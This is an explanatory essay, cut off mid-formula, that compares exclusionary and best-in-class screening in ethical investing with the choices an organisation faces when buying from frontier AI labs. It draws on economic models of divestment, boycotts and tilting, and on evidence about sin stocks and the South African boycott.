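# Best-in-Class and Exclusionary Screening in Ethical Investing as Models for Choosing AI Vendors

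## Two ways to screen an industry and the choice facing an AI buyer

Ethical investors choose investments partly on moral, social or environmental grounds. They have long disagreed about how to treat industries that do harm, such as oil, tobacco or weapons. Some refuse to own any company in the industry, which is called exclusionary screening. Others own only the companies with the best records in the industry, which is called best-in-class screening.

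Organisations that buy AI services face a similar choice. A few companies, known as frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, and many people, including some of the labs' founders, think this work is dangerous. A buyer can pay the lab it judges safest or pay none of them. Investors have decades of experience with their version of this choice, and the question is how much of that experience applies to customers.

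### The screens applied to five companies

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international network of investors, has agreed on a set of definitions with two other industry bodies. They define a screen as a rule with stated criteria that determines whether an investment is permissible. The rule applies to each company separately, not to the portfolio average. An exclusionary screen uses environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria to determine what an investor may not hold. A best-in-class screen uses them to determine what an investor may hold, by comparing each company with its peers. PRI adds that a screen should be called best-in-class only if it requires at least a better-than-median rank or better-than-average performance within the peer group.

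Suppose a sector consists of five cement makers of equal size, and a rating firm has scored each from 0 to 100.

| Company | Score | Tonnes of CO2 per $1m of revenue | Exclusionary screen | Best-in-class screen (above median) | Minimum score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 82 | 300 | refuse | hold | hold |
| Birch | 67 | 400 | refuse | hold | hold |
| Cedar | 55 | 500 | refuse | refuse | hold |
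| Dogwood | 38 | 700 | refuse | refuse | hold |
| Elm | 21 | 1,100 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The exclusionary investor holds none of the companies. The best-in-class investor holds Alder and Birch, but not Cedar, because its score is exactly the median. But the average score is 52.6, so an investor who asks for better-than-average performance would hold Cedar too, and could honestly use the same label. Best-in-class investing also depends on the scores, whereas an exclusionary investor needs to know only that a company makes cement. EDHEC, a French business school, regards best-in-class as the more objective method because rating firms compute the scores, but adds that those firms' ratings still differ widely.

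The labels overlap in practice. PRI points out that a screen for above-average environmental scores could be called exclusionary, positive or best-in-class, since it lets some companies in by keeping others out. The important distinction for the comparison with AI is between refusing every company in a sector, regardless of how its conduct compares with its peers', and choosing among those companies.

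A minimum-standard screen, which the investment industry calls "norms-based", holds companies to a fixed standard instead of ranking them. The standard usually comes from international rules such as those of the UN or the International Labour Organization. All or none of the companies in a sector might meet it. If all five cement makers gained ten points, Elm would pass the minimum of 30, while the best-in-class investor would still hold only Alder and Birch.

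Tilting means investing less in a harmful sector while still holding the companies in it that have reformed. Suppose cement makes up 5% of the stock market, and Alder and Birch earned their scores by rebuilding their kilns. A best-in-class investor can keep the full 5% in cement, split between those two companies. An investor who tilts might put in 2%, again only in Alder and Birch. Economic models represent best-in-class investing as tilting, and the formal argument for it depends on a dirty company still being rewarded if it reforms.

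In engagement, which is not a form of screening, the investor stays an owner and uses votes, shareholder resolutions or private meetings to change what the company does. Someone who believes in engagement might buy Elm because it has the most to improve.

### From church exclusions to sector leaders

Exclusion is much older than best-in-class screening, and it began with religion. In 1758 Philadelphia's Quakers resolved to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, preached against making money in trades that ruined a neighbour's health. Church investors later avoided investing in alcohol, tobacco and gambling. In the 1970s and 1980s universities, churches and public pension funds sold their shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Selling existing shares in an excluded company or sector is called divestment.

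Best-in-class investing could not begin until there were people who could grade companies across a whole market. The Dow Jones Sustainability World Index, launched in 1999, selected roughly the top tenth of companies in each industry, including oil. FTSE4Good, which followed in 2001, mixed the two practices by initially excluding tobacco and weapons makers.

Nobody now publishes a worldwide total for sustainable investment. GSIA's *Global Sustainable Investment Review 2024* (2025), from an alliance of national investor associations, explains that the United States and Europe could no longer supply the data. What remains is a count of investment funds by the approaches they disclose in legal filings. At the end of 2024, according to GSIA's *Global Sustainable Investment Review 2024 Data Annex* (2025), funds with $16.8 trillion in assets disclosed at least one approach:

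| Approach | Fund assets, end of 2024 | Share of the $16.8tn | Share in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | $14.8tn | 89% | 27% |
| Exclusionary screening | $12.4tn | 74% | 74% |
| Minimum-standard screening | $10.5tn | 63% | 27% |
| Best-in-class screening | $3.1tn | 19% | 40% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because most funds combine approaches. Assets under best-in-class screens grew almost ninefold in those six years, but their share of the total fell by half. These figures mainly reflect Europe, which accounts for 86% of the assets and has rules that push funds to disclose. In Japan, by contrast, best-in-class screens cover more of the assets (77%) than exclusions do (33%). For the United States, US SIF's *US Sustainable Investing Trends 2025/2026* (2025) reports that managers explicitly market $6.6 trillion of a total $61.7 trillion as sustainable, and GreenMoney's *Executive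 Summary* of the same research reports that 72% of surveyed investors use exclusions.

None of these figures measures the money withheld from an industry. A fund that excludes a few weapons makers and owns everything else adds its entire value to the exclusionary total. Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* similarly lists 1,731 institutions with a combined value of about $40.76 trillion. The fossil-fuel shares they sold would amount to a small fraction of that.

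### A buyer with a million dollars

Consider an organisation that spends $1 million a year on AI. It can spend the money in three ways:

- It can compare the frontier labs on safety and give the whole contract to the one it judges safest. This is best-in-class screening.
- It can refuse every frontier lab and spend the million on conventional software, staff or less capable models from other companies. This is exclusionary screening.
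- It can buy on price and quality without regard to safety, as most customers buy most things.

The baseline is the purchase an organisation would make on price and quality alone. If the organisation would choose the same lab with a safety screen, the screen hasn't changed where its money goes.

The intermediate strategies also have counterparts in AI purchasing. A buyer could set a minimum standard and buy from any lab that publishes a safety framework. It could tilt, cutting its AI spending to $600,000 and reserving that for labs that have taken some costly step to reduce risk. Or it could engage, staying with its present supplier and asking for better testing as a condition of renewal, though it would not have a shareholder's vote.

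The buyer's money also reaches the company more directly than most investors' money does. Someone who buys existing shares on the secondary market pays the previous owner, not the company. The purchase can influence the company only through the share price, which affects the cost of capital, the return a company must offer to those who fund it. A cement maker that has to offer investors 8% will build a plant that it expects to earn 9%. If enough investors shun the company and it has to offer 10%, it will drop the plan. New money, such as a loan, the purchase of newly issued shares or a customer's payment, goes to the company itself. The organisation's million is new money, but it arrives as revenue, and the lab must spend part of it on the computing that serves the customer.

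### Fossil fuels as the model for AI

Much of the argument over divestment has been among people who already regard advanced AI as a threat, often in online forums. Those who favour the fossil-fuel model point out that the dangers of climate change and AI both come from the sum of everybody's contributions, which no one controls, so anyone who thinks the danger grave should at least not add to it. One participant accepted that climate campaigners may burn some fuel in their daily lives, but thought a campaigner who ran a contest for the best steak grilled over coal would deserve strange looks. The participant saw little difference when people who warn about AI promote its use. The supposed benefit of divestment is partly political, since governments find it easier to regulate an industry that is unpopular and not very profitable.

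Opponents answer that so much money is going into AI that a few abstainers make little difference. They add that institutions gave up fossil fuels around the time solar power and batteries became cheap, and that AI has no such substitute. Supporters of abstaining reply that specialised software and human staff can do much of what people buy AI for. Another objection is that profit-minded traders will buy any shares an ethical investor sells, but this applies less to customers. The advocate of the fossil-fuel comparison accepted the objection for second-hand shares but counted buying AI products as a real contribution to the industry.

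Another objection is that shaming AI companies would do the most damage to those most capable of shame. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* makes this argument on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read among people concerned with AI risk. The essay, written when OpenAI was best known for GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, imagines oil companies and environmentalists attending the same parties, as AI developers and AI safety researchers do. It argues that if the safety side began a climate-style shaming campaign, the companies hurt most would be, at that time, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lead would pass to rivals who cared less. The essay presents the choice as superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, but notes that the dates are invented and that a gap of thirty years might change the answer.

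For a buyer, this argument counts against exclusion but not against best-in-class screening. It holds only if the labs with a reputation for safety really behave better than those behind them, and if losing customers slows them more than it slows their rivals. An organisation that refuses to buy from any frontier lab, including the careless ones, isn't obviously doing what the essay warns against.

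The dispute over shares has also concerned what divesting costs the investor. A reader replying to Benjamin Todd's *AI stocks could crash* likened AI safety donors who hold AI shares to climate donors who hold oil shares. The reader worried most about the conflict of interest, since donors whose fortunes rise with the labs have a reason to treat them leniently and to consider a pause in AI development unrealistic. Bad publicity was the reader's second concern. The third was the direct effect on demand for the shares, which the reader thought could still matter if it set off further selling, as divestment over South Africa eventually had. Another participant asked how a shift of $1 million, or even $1 billion, in demand for AI shares would affect the pace of AI, but got no estimate. Todd shared the worry about bias but thought divesting from AI would cost far more than divesting from oil.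 If AI transformed the economy, investors without AI shares could forgo 95% or more of the returns that AI shareholders would earn, and with them most of what they could have given away. On balance, Todd was uneasy but opposed divestment.

As a customer, the organisation with $1 million gives up the use of the best models under exclusion, rather than investment returns. That loss may be small or large, depending on its work.

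By 2026 the question had reached ordinary investors. In *Can investors with ethical considerations really avoid AI?*, Aylward (2026) wrote for financial advisers about people who want AI screened out of their portfolios, and described this as complicated. In *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors*, Ellmen (2026) described sustainable funds that had invested heavily in the big technology companies before the AI boom and now found them harder to justify, in a year when more than 500 American municipalities blocked or curbed data centres. Customers, meanwhile, were hearing calls to drop a single product. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum post, took the Montgomery bus boycott as its model.

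### Avoiding complicity and changing outcomes

People screen for two reasons that are easily confused. One is to avoid complicity in something they think is wrong. The other is to change outcomes so that companies do less harm.

Avoiding complicity is a serious aim, even when it has no economic effect. A pacifist who refuses to own shares in an arms maker has done what they set out to do, even if someone else buys the shares and the price doesn't move. Likewise, an organisation that believes nobody should be training frontier models has a reason not to pay for the training, even if its million demonstrably makes no difference. Best-in-class screening suits that organisation less well than a buyer who objects only to carelessness, because the safest lab also trains frontier models. It is hard to decide how far complicity extends. The reader who urged Todd's audience to divest was still willing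 to tolerate index funds, arguing that nobody can withdraw from society altogether, and gave the example of a vegan who accepts letters from a postal worker who eats meat.

Evidence about prices, loans and company conduct is relevant when the aim is to change outcomes. The test of that aim is real-world effect, meaning a change in what companies do, or in the harm they cause, that would not have happened without the investor's or buyer's choice. A portfolio can improve on every published measure without any such change. FTSE Russell's *Sustainable Investment Insights October 2024* (2024) reports that its Global Choice indices, which leave out fossil fuels and certain other products, have a carbon intensity 44% to 55% lower. That reduction reflects which companies are in the index and would appear even if no company had cut its emissions.

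The five cement makers show how much a portfolio's average emissions can differ from its real-world effect. If each has $1 billion of revenue, together they emit 3 million tonnes a year, and an investor with equal holdings in all five has a portfolio that averages 600 tonnes per $1 million of revenue. Moving everything into Alder and Birch lowers that average by 42%, to 350, but the sector still emits 3 million tonnes. Suppose another investor keeps all five and persuades Elm to refit its plant, cutting Elm's emissions from 1,100 tonnes per $1 million of revenue to 800. The sector then emits 300,000 fewer tonnes a year. If Elm would not have refitted the plant otherwise, the whole reduction is the investor's real-world effect, even though the portfolio still averages 540 tonnes, well above the best-in-class portfolio's 350.

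The organisation with $1 million can make the same mistake. Its purchasing record improves as soon as it moves its contract from a lab with a poor safety score to one with a good score. To find out whether the move affected the labs, someone would have to check whether the lab that lost the contract changed its testing or just sold the same computing time to another customer.

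## What economic models predict for each strategy

An investor's choice changes a company's conduct only if it alters something the company's managers care about. Economists have mostly studied how that choice affects the company's share price. In their models, the better strategy depends on how much harm the company can remove and whether its managers believe reform will win investors back.

### Fewer owners to share the risk

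*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models what happens when some investors, called green, refuse to own polluters. The remaining investors must hold more of the polluters' shares and bear more of their risk, which they will do only at a lower share price. That lower price raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter can pay to reform, after which green investors will buy its shares. It does so when its share price would rise by more than the reform costs.

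*The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment* (Schirnhofer, 2010), a thesis that Zechner supervised, sets out the model's equations and main numerical example. Half the companies are clean and half pollute. Each has expected earnings of 10, and reform costs a polluter 0.5. No polluter reforms until green investors make up 25% of all investors. At that point a polluter's cost of capital is about 9.5%, compared with 3.9% for the first company to reform. The reformed company's capital is so cheap because green investors want to spread their risk by holding a stake in its line of business, and they have few such companies to choose from. With no green investors, the same equations give polluters a cost of capital of 8.1%, so exclusion by a quarter of the market adds about one and a half percentage points.

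The 25% threshold depends on the cost of reform. If reform costs twice as much, green investors must make up about 60% of the market before any polluter reforms. If it costs a fifth as much, a few green investors are enough. The threshold also rises to about 60% when only a quarter of companies are polluters, because other investors then have fewer polluters' shares to absorb, so the price of those shares falls less.

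Using values they considered realistic, Heinkel and colleagues concluded that green investors would need to hold more than 20% of the market before even one polluter would reform. Green investors held at most 10% at the time. In Schirnhofer's example, a 10% share would raise a polluter's cost of capital by half a percentage point, to about 8.6%, and no polluter would reform. Today's far larger totals for exclusionary investing don't show that green investors have passed the 20% threshold, because those totals include funds that exclude very little.

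Heinkel and colleagues call this exclusionary investing, but their green investors buy any polluter that reforms, and the prospect of gaining them as shareholders gives polluters a financial reason to reform. An investor who refused every oil company regardless of its conduct would lower all their share prices alike and give none of them a reason to change. The model also leaves out such an investor's main goal, which is to stop the companies from growing.

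### Starving the company or rewarding reform

Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2024), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, added growth to the model and let the investor choose a strategy. They consider one company in a harmful industry, one responsible investor large enough to move its share price, and many ordinary investors who dislike risk. Events happen in this order:

1. The responsible investor announces how many shares to expect them to buy if the company reforms, and how many if it doesn't.
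2. The company's manager decides whether to take a corrective action, a costly step that reduces the harm the company causes. An oil company might invest in clean energy, or a drinks company might cut the alcohol in its products. The action lowers the company's value, since otherwise the manager would take it anyway.
3. The company issues new shares to pay for an expansion. The higher its share price, the more money it raises and the more it grows.
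4. The company earns its profits and does harm in proportion to its size. A reformed company does less harm per unit of size, but always some.

Under full exclusion, the responsible investor never buys the harmful company's shares. Ordinary investors must then hold all of them, which pushes the price as low as it will go and keeps the company's expansion small. But the investor treats the manager the same whether or not the company reforms. In a summary of an early version of the paper, Edmans and colleagues compare this to paying a manager a flat salary, which is cheap but gives no incentive. Under tilting, the investor buys shares only if the company reforms. The purchase rewards the manager by raising the share price, but it also helps a harmful company expand.

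The manager will reform if the promised purchase is large enough to make up for the cost. The minimum is

required purchase = c(1 + q) / (γσ² × [ω + (1 − ω)z])

Here c is the cost of reform, and q is the number of new shares issued for each existing one. The term γσ² combines the company's riskiness with ordinary investors' dislike of risk and determines how far a purchase moves the price. The manager weights today's share price by ω and the company's long-term value by 1 − ω. The last term, z, lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the company is raising more money for more profitable projects. An investor who cares only about harm buys exactly this minimum, because any further shares would fund growth.

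Tilting therefore does better when reform removes much of the harm, when reform is cheap, and when the manager cares a lot about the share price. A manager who cares only about the share price will reform as long as the price doesn't fall. The investor then has to buy only enough shares to offset the cost of reform, so the company grows no more than it would have under exclusion, and even a slight reduction in harm makes tilting the better strategy. The paper points out that a manager's short-term outlook, which is often criticized, can be good for society in this case.

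Up to a point, exclusion works better the more new capital a company needs. But the more a company is about to build, the more it matters that it builds something cleaner, and this second effect is stronger for companies with very large and profitable expansions.

Edmans and colleagues suggest that exclusion may suit controversial weapons, whose makers can do little to reduce the harm, and that tilting may suit fossil fuels. They cite Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen, who found that the fossil-fuel industry produces more green patents than almost any other. This is evidence that oil companies can develop cleaner technology, but the argument for tilting depends on how much harm they would remove in return for a higher share price, which patent counts don't measure.

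Their version of best-in-class also differs from the usual one. They say an investor choosing among several companies should buy those that have reduced their harm the most, not those that do the least harm. Among the five cement makers, this investor would reward Elm for refitting its plant, even though Alder would still be far cleaner. An ordinary best-in-class screen would reward Elm only if the refit lifted it into the top half.

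### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not the paper's calibration. A company starts with a size of 100 and does one unit of harm per unit of size. Exclusion shrinks it by 10%. Tilting lets it grow by 5% but leads it to cut its harm per unit of size by 20%.

| | Size | Harm per unit | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Exclusion | 90 | 1.00 | 90 |
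| Tilting, with real reform | 105 | 0.80 | 84 |
| Tilting, with sham reform | 105 | 1.00 | 105 |

Tilting results in less harm here, 84 units compared with 90 under exclusion. The two strategies tie if the company cuts its harm per unit of size by 14.3%, because the larger company under tilting then also does 90 units of harm. In general, the break-even cut is 1 minus the ratio of the company's size under exclusion to its size under tilting. The threshold in the paper takes the same form when the investor cares only about harm.

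The break-even cut depends heavily on how much exclusion shrinks the company. If exclusion made it only 2% smaller, a 6.7% cut in harm would be enough to make tilting the better strategy. If exclusion made it 30% smaller, reform would have to remove a third of the harm. An investor who knows that a company has reformed still can't tell which strategy is better without estimating how exclusion affects prices and growth.

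Reform may also be a sham. If the investor buys the shares but the reform is real only half the time, expected harm is 94.5, halfway between 84 and 105, and exclusion does less harm. The reform would have to be real at least 71% of the time for tilting to match exclusion. That threshold is lower if real reforms cut harm more. If a real reform cut harm per unit by 40%, total harm would be 63, and the average would be 84 even if half of such reforms were shams.

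Edmans and colleagues extend their model to an investor who sees only a signal, such as an ESG rating, that may be wrong. A manager who knows that a real reform might go unnoticed will want a bigger reward for attempting it. If the signal is right with probability τ, the necessary reward is proportional to 1/(2τ − 1). A rating that is right 90% of the time requires a reward 1.25 times as large as a nearly perfect rating does. At 75% the reward must double, and at 60% it must be five times as large. Bigger rewards fund more expansion, so poor ratings strengthen the case for exclusion, which doesn't depend on them.

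Investors may be reluctant to act on their own research. In an article for PRI, Edmans and colleagues describe an investor who discovers that a badly rated company has reformed. Clients and the press can see only the rating, so they may accuse the investor of greenwashing for buying the shares. If the accusation would do enough damage, the investor will follow the public rating and has no reason to do the research.

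The paper also addresses the objection that profit-seeking traders will buy whatever an ethical investor sells. The authors add to the model a large trader who buys half the shares the responsible investor leaves. When such a trader is certain to appear, exclusion has half its former effect on the price, and a tilting investor must promise to buy twice as many shares to bring about reform. The objection therefore weakens the case for both strategies, but more so for exclusion, because it leaves more shares for the trader to buy.

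### Promises an investor would rather break

The analysis so far assumes that the investor keeps its promise to buy reformed companies. Edmans and colleagues give reasons why some investors would. A fund's legal mandate may require it to hold such companies, and British regulators recognise "sustainability improvers" as a category of fund. But a fund can rearrange its holdings shortly before it reports them, and many promises have no legal force.

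In the illustration, suppose the company has reformed and now does 0.8 units of harm per unit of size. If the investor buys the shares as promised, the company grows to 105 and does 84 units of harm, but if the investor breaks the promise, it shrinks to 90 and does only 72. An investor who cares only about harm will therefore break the promise. The manager expects this and doesn't reform, so the result is the same as under plain exclusion, with 90 units of harm.

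Some interest in profit can make the promise believable. Ordinary investors will sell at a discount to shed risk, so a large investor can make money by buying from them. If the large investor cares about both profit and harm, it buys more after a reform, because each purchase then does less damage. But an investor who cares almost entirely about profit buys a similar amount whether or not the manager reforms, so the manager again has no reason to reform. In the 2024 version, this analysis was an extension. The main results concerned an investor who could make a binding promise, and for that investor, caring more about profit always led to more harm.

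In the newest version of the paper, Edmans and colleagues focus on an investor who can't commit to future trades. The company reforms only if the investor's social concern is neither too weak nor too strong. Stronger concern can backfire because the investor excludes the company even after good signs of reform. In the earlier versions, an investor chose exclusion either because it reduced harm more or because it was the only strategy the investor could stick to. The newest version emphasizes the second explanation, so campaigners can infer little about whether exclusion works best from its popularity among investors with the strongest social concern.

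The paper's conclusion about disclosure has also changed. In the 2024 version, better information helped tilting, because a manager who could count on investors noticing a reform would accept a smaller reward. In the newest version, more disclosure can discourage reform. Reform costs money, and when a company reveals more about it, the share price reflects more of that cost, so the manager gains less from reforming. The theory alone doesn't determine which of these opposing effects is larger in a given market.

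Responsible investors can also give polluters a reason to delay reform, a different weakness that appears in a model described by the University of Rochester. Kopytov, one of the researchers, explains that instead of selling directly to responsible investors at a low price, a polluter can sell to a financial investor, who will later sell to them for more. The polluter can collect part of that later gain now, which lets it put off reform. Kopytov's suggested remedy is also a promise, a public commitment by responsible investors to pay a premium for companies that have already cleaned up.

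### Votes, divestment and boycotts

Investors who keep their shares can also vote. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) compares voting with divestment and consumer boycotts. In its model, each company either stays dirty and does harm worth h, or pays δ to become clean. Society gains from the clean-up if h is greater than δ. Some people are socially responsible, meaning they give other people's welfare some fraction of the weight they give their own.

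The paper illustrates the power of voting with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste called PFOA instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, would have borne $3.8 million of the cost. They would have favoured burning the waste only if they gave other people's welfare at least 1% of the weight they gave their own. A small investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents. If such investors had held most of the votes, almost any concern for others would have been enough to stop the pollution.

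This result depends on shareholders having a binding vote on whether the company becomes clean. Edmans and colleagues object that no such vote exists. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that some companies, such as Facebook, are controlled by one person, and that American rules limit what shareholders can put to a vote. In their model, shareholders who count the harm but ignore the cost to other owners will also vote for clean-ups that cost more than they are worth.

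Their model of boycotts is the closest of all to the position of someone buying AI. Boycotters refuse the products of dirty companies and pay a little more for those of clean ones. The number of companies that become clean is

clean companies = θN − θ(1 − θ)δ/τ

where θ is the fraction of consumers who boycott, N is the number of companies, and τ measures how far the price must fall before other customers buy what the boycotters leave (it is unrelated to the τ used above for ratings). Suppose there are 100 companies and δ/τ is 50. If 20% of consumers join the boycott, 12 companies become clean. If other customers were readier to step in, so that δ/τ was 75, only 8 would.

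The formula for divestment is the same except that investors' risk aversion replaces τ. The authors think that demand for shares usually responds more to price than demand for goods does, so a campaigner would often do better to recruit customers than shareholders. Skilled workers may be even harder to replace, which would make refusing to work for dirty companies more effective than a boycott or divestment. Edmans and colleagues make a related point in their PRI article, where they call the usual comparison of divestment with boycotts a "false analogy". An investor can sell a share only if someone else buys it, but a customer who leaves reduces the company's revenue unless another customer replaces them.

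A boycott still needs people to join, and each of them must decide whether joining is worth the extra cost. Broccardo and colleagues find that nobody joins unless the most responsible people would pay at least three-quarters of the clean-up cost themselves to prevent the harm. If every company faced DuPont's choice, those people would have to give others' welfare about 4% of the weight they gave their own. That is modest altruism, but millions of times more than the small shareholder needed to vote for the clean-up. A boycott can also succeed when it shouldn't, because people may join even if the clean-up costs society more than the harm it prevents.

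Boycotters are tempted to break their promises once enough companies have paid to become clean, because the dirty product is then cheaper. Edmans's investor breaks a promise out of too much concern about harm, whereas a boycotter does so to save money. Visible commitments by large buyers are easier to trust. For example, Unilever announced in June 2020 that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year, which outsiders could easily check.

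For an AI buyer, the boycott in this model corresponds to best-in-class screening, not exclusion, because the boycotters still buy from clean companies. An organisation that refused every frontier lab would reduce every lab's revenue but give none a reason to become the clean one. However, the model treats people's values as fixed, so, as its authors say, it leaves out how a boycott or divestment campaign can affect public opinion.

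### Paying extra for clean production

In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2019) study an investor who supplies new money on condition that a company uses a clean technology. The company can't raise as much as it would like because outside investors worry that its owner will slack off once the money arrives. Dirty production is more profitable, so ordinary investors will fund more of it, and an owner who wants to run a large business chooses the dirty technology. A responsible investor can change that choice by offering enough additional funding for a bigger clean business. For example, the company can issue a green bond, which is a loan tied to the clean technology, alongside an ordinary bond.

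The additional funding loses money, since ordinary investors would have supplied it if it paid. So the investor must value the avoided harm enough to accept the loss, and must care about harm from companies it doesn't own. Suppose a company is about to build a dirty plant that will do 100 units of harm. A responsible fund could instead pay for a large clean plant that does 30 units, at a loss of $2 million. If the fund counts only the harm in its own portfolio, that harm would rise from zero to 30 units and the fund would also lose $2 million, so it declines and the company builds the dirty plant. A fund that counts harm wherever it occurs would be avoiding 70 units for the same $2 million.

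Oehmke and Opp recommend ranking investments by this kind of real-world effect. A company that remains quite harmful can therefore rank above one that would have been clean anyway, if the investment prevents something much worse. An AI buyer who took the same approach would ask which lab would behave differently because of the contract, which may not be the lab with the best safety record.

Oehmke and Opp's model depends on the parties being able to write the choice of technology into a contract. Edmans and colleagues assume instead that nobody can specify in advance every step a company might take, so their investor judges the company afterwards. Oehmke and Opp's model also requires responsible investors to have plenty of capital and act together, and clean producers to be short of capital. A company that can already raise all it wants has little to gain from the investors' offer. Their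 model doesn't test exclusion either, because it assumes that ordinary investors will supply as much capital as is profitable at the going rate, so a responsible investor who simply stays away has no effect on the company.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Edmans and colleagues argue that their results extend to loans and venture capital, which also supply new money. They mention Lloyds, which in October 2022 became the first British bank to announce that it would not finance new oil and gas projects. Such a policy can limit expansion, but lending to the best companies in the industry may encourage others to reform.

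### What an AI buyer would need

Customers face a similar trade-off to shareholders if revenue helps a lab grow. In the models, buying from a lab is better than buying from none for an organisation with $1 million to spend when the lab takes a safety measure that greatly reduces harm, buyers can see that it has done so, and they can credibly promise to reward it.

How much harm a safety measure removes depends on what the buyer fears. A buyer worried about criminals misusing chatbots might find that good filters remove much of the danger, while one who thinks no lab yet knows how to control a much more capable model may see the same filters as a minor improvement. For the latter, frontier AI resembles controversial weapons more than fossil fuels, and the economic models point towards exclusion.

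Measures that an outsider can check are better for visibility. A buyer can more easily confirm that a lab let independent testers examine a model before release than that its staff take safety seriously. If buyers reward labs for their scores on a safety scorecard, a lab may improve its score without reducing the danger, as in the example of sham reform.

A contract can help make the promise credible, for instance by letting the buyer leave if the lab abandons the measure. The promise is also more credible if the buyer gets a lot of value from the model, because it then has a reason to keep paying a lab that has reformed, just as an interest in profit gives Edmans's investor a reason to buy. But if the buyer needs the model so badly that it would pay whether or not the lab reforms, the lab has nothing to gain by reforming.

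The reward must also cover the cost of the measure, and the investor in these models is usually a large fund or a coordinated group. If a safety measure costs a lab $50 million a year and the lab keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving the customer, a $1 million annual contract contributes $400,000. The lab would need 125 such buyers, all making their business depend on the same measure, to break even.

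## Whether exclusion raises the cost of capital

In these models, exclusion shrinks a harmful company only by raising its cost of capital, so its effect depends on how large the rise is. The rise is hard to measure because a share, unlike a loan, has no stated rate, and researchers have to infer the return its buyers expect from its price. Take a company that earns $8 a share every year and pays it all out. At a price of $100, its shareholders get 8%, which is what its share capital costs. If ethical investors sell and the price falls to $99, the next buyer gets 8.08%, a rise of eight basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

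Researchers have tested whether a company's share price falls when investors exclude it and whether those who buy the shares afterwards earn higher returns.

### The South African boycott

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied the campaign by legislators and shareholders against companies in apartheid South Africa, which they considered the most important boycott of its kind up to then. They examined how markets reacted to this pressure and to companies' announcements that they were leaving the country. If the boycott had raised the cost of capital, shares in companies with South African operations should have fallen on news of pressure and recovered on news of a withdrawal. Teoh and colleagues found little discernible effect on the value of those companies, on the banks that did business there, or on South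 Africa's own financial markets.

They attribute this to how little the companies had at stake in South Africa. If a multinational earned 1% of its profits there, losing that business entirely would have reduced its value by only about 1%. A change of that size is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in a share price. In later American data, the daily returns of the average share had a standard deviation of nearly 4%. The study is therefore good evidence against a large financial penalty, but a penalty of eight basis points could have gone undetected.

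The boycott also differed from a blanket exclusion because a company could end it by leaving South Africa. Teoh and colleagues found weak evidence that institutions bought more of a company's shares after it left. Tilting relies on this kind of reward, although here it was too small to show up in prices. These findings don't measure the campaign's political effect.

### Tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares

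A tobacco company can't win back investors who object to it by closing one foreign subsidiary, and many institutions have avoided the industry for decades. If exclusion affects prices anywhere, it should affect them in tobacco. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) identified 193 American companies that made tobacco or alcohol or ran gambling businesses at some time between 1926 and 2006. They compared these "sin stocks" with otherwise similar companies in food, soft drinks, entertainment, restaurants and hotels.

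Institutions owned about 23% of the average sin company's shares between 1980 and 2006, against 28% for comparable companies. The shortfall came from investors who answer to the public, such as pension funds, universities, banks and insurers. Mutual funds and independent advisers, a category that includes hedge funds, held as much of sin companies as of others. An average of 1.3 analysts followed each sin company, against 1.7 for comparable companies.

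The shares then earned unusually high returns. Between 1965 and 2006, an investor who bought them and bet against the comparable companies would have made 26 basis points a month after adjustment for standard sources of risk. A second method, which compares individual companies with similar characteristics, gave 29 basis points a month, or about 3.5% a year. Without tobacco, the figure was 21 basis points a month, or about 2.5% a year. Hong and Kacperczyk found a similar premium in Canada and seven European markets, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

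High past returns don't prove that a company's capital was expensive. For years investors feared that lawsuits would ruin the tobacco companies, which reached a settlement with American state governments in 1997. If the industry did better than investors had feared, part of its return was a surprise, not something they had demanded in advance. Hong and Kacperczyk therefore also looked at prices. Relative to measures such as profits and the book value of assets, sin companies were worth 15% to 20% less than comparable ones. By their calculation, that discount corresponds to an extra return of about 2% a year. The result is similar for the company that pays $8 a share. If its shares sell for $80 to $85 instead of $100, its cost of capital is between 9.4% and 10%.

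That discount may still reflect more than disapproval. Buyers of tobacco shares want compensation for the risk of lawsuits, and they want more of it when few other investors share the risk. Luo and Balvers (2015), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, concluded that lawsuits, neglect by investors and the difficulty of trading the shares could not readily explain the extra return on boycotted shares, which they attribute to the boycott itself. Investors who hold boycotted shares also want a higher return on any asset whose price moves with those shares, so some companies that nobody boycotts pay more for capital as well.

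Estimates of the premium vary with the method. The later version of that paper, *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, mentions a study by Fabozzi, Ma and Oliphant in which sin stocks returned 19% a year between 1970 and 2007 while the market returned less than 8%. That study compared sin stocks with the plain market average, so the gap is not an estimate of what exclusion costs a company. Statman and Glushkov found that shares acceptable to ethical investors trailed shunned shares by 2.6% a year between 1991 and 2007, which is much closer to Hong and Kacperczyk's result.

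Sin companies could get around exclusion by borrowing. Hong and Kacperczyk found that they relied more on debt than their peers did, as one would expect if exclusion made selling shares expensive and lenders were less exposed to public disapproval.

### What 2% of investors can do

An ethical index leaves out far more than tobacco and gambling. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate that this broader kind of exclusion has almost no effect on the cost of capital. They compare a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some refuse "dirty" shares and the rest have to hold them. The refusal widens the gap between what dirty and clean companies pay for capital by approximately

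market premium × D × [x / (1 − x)] × (1 − ρ²)

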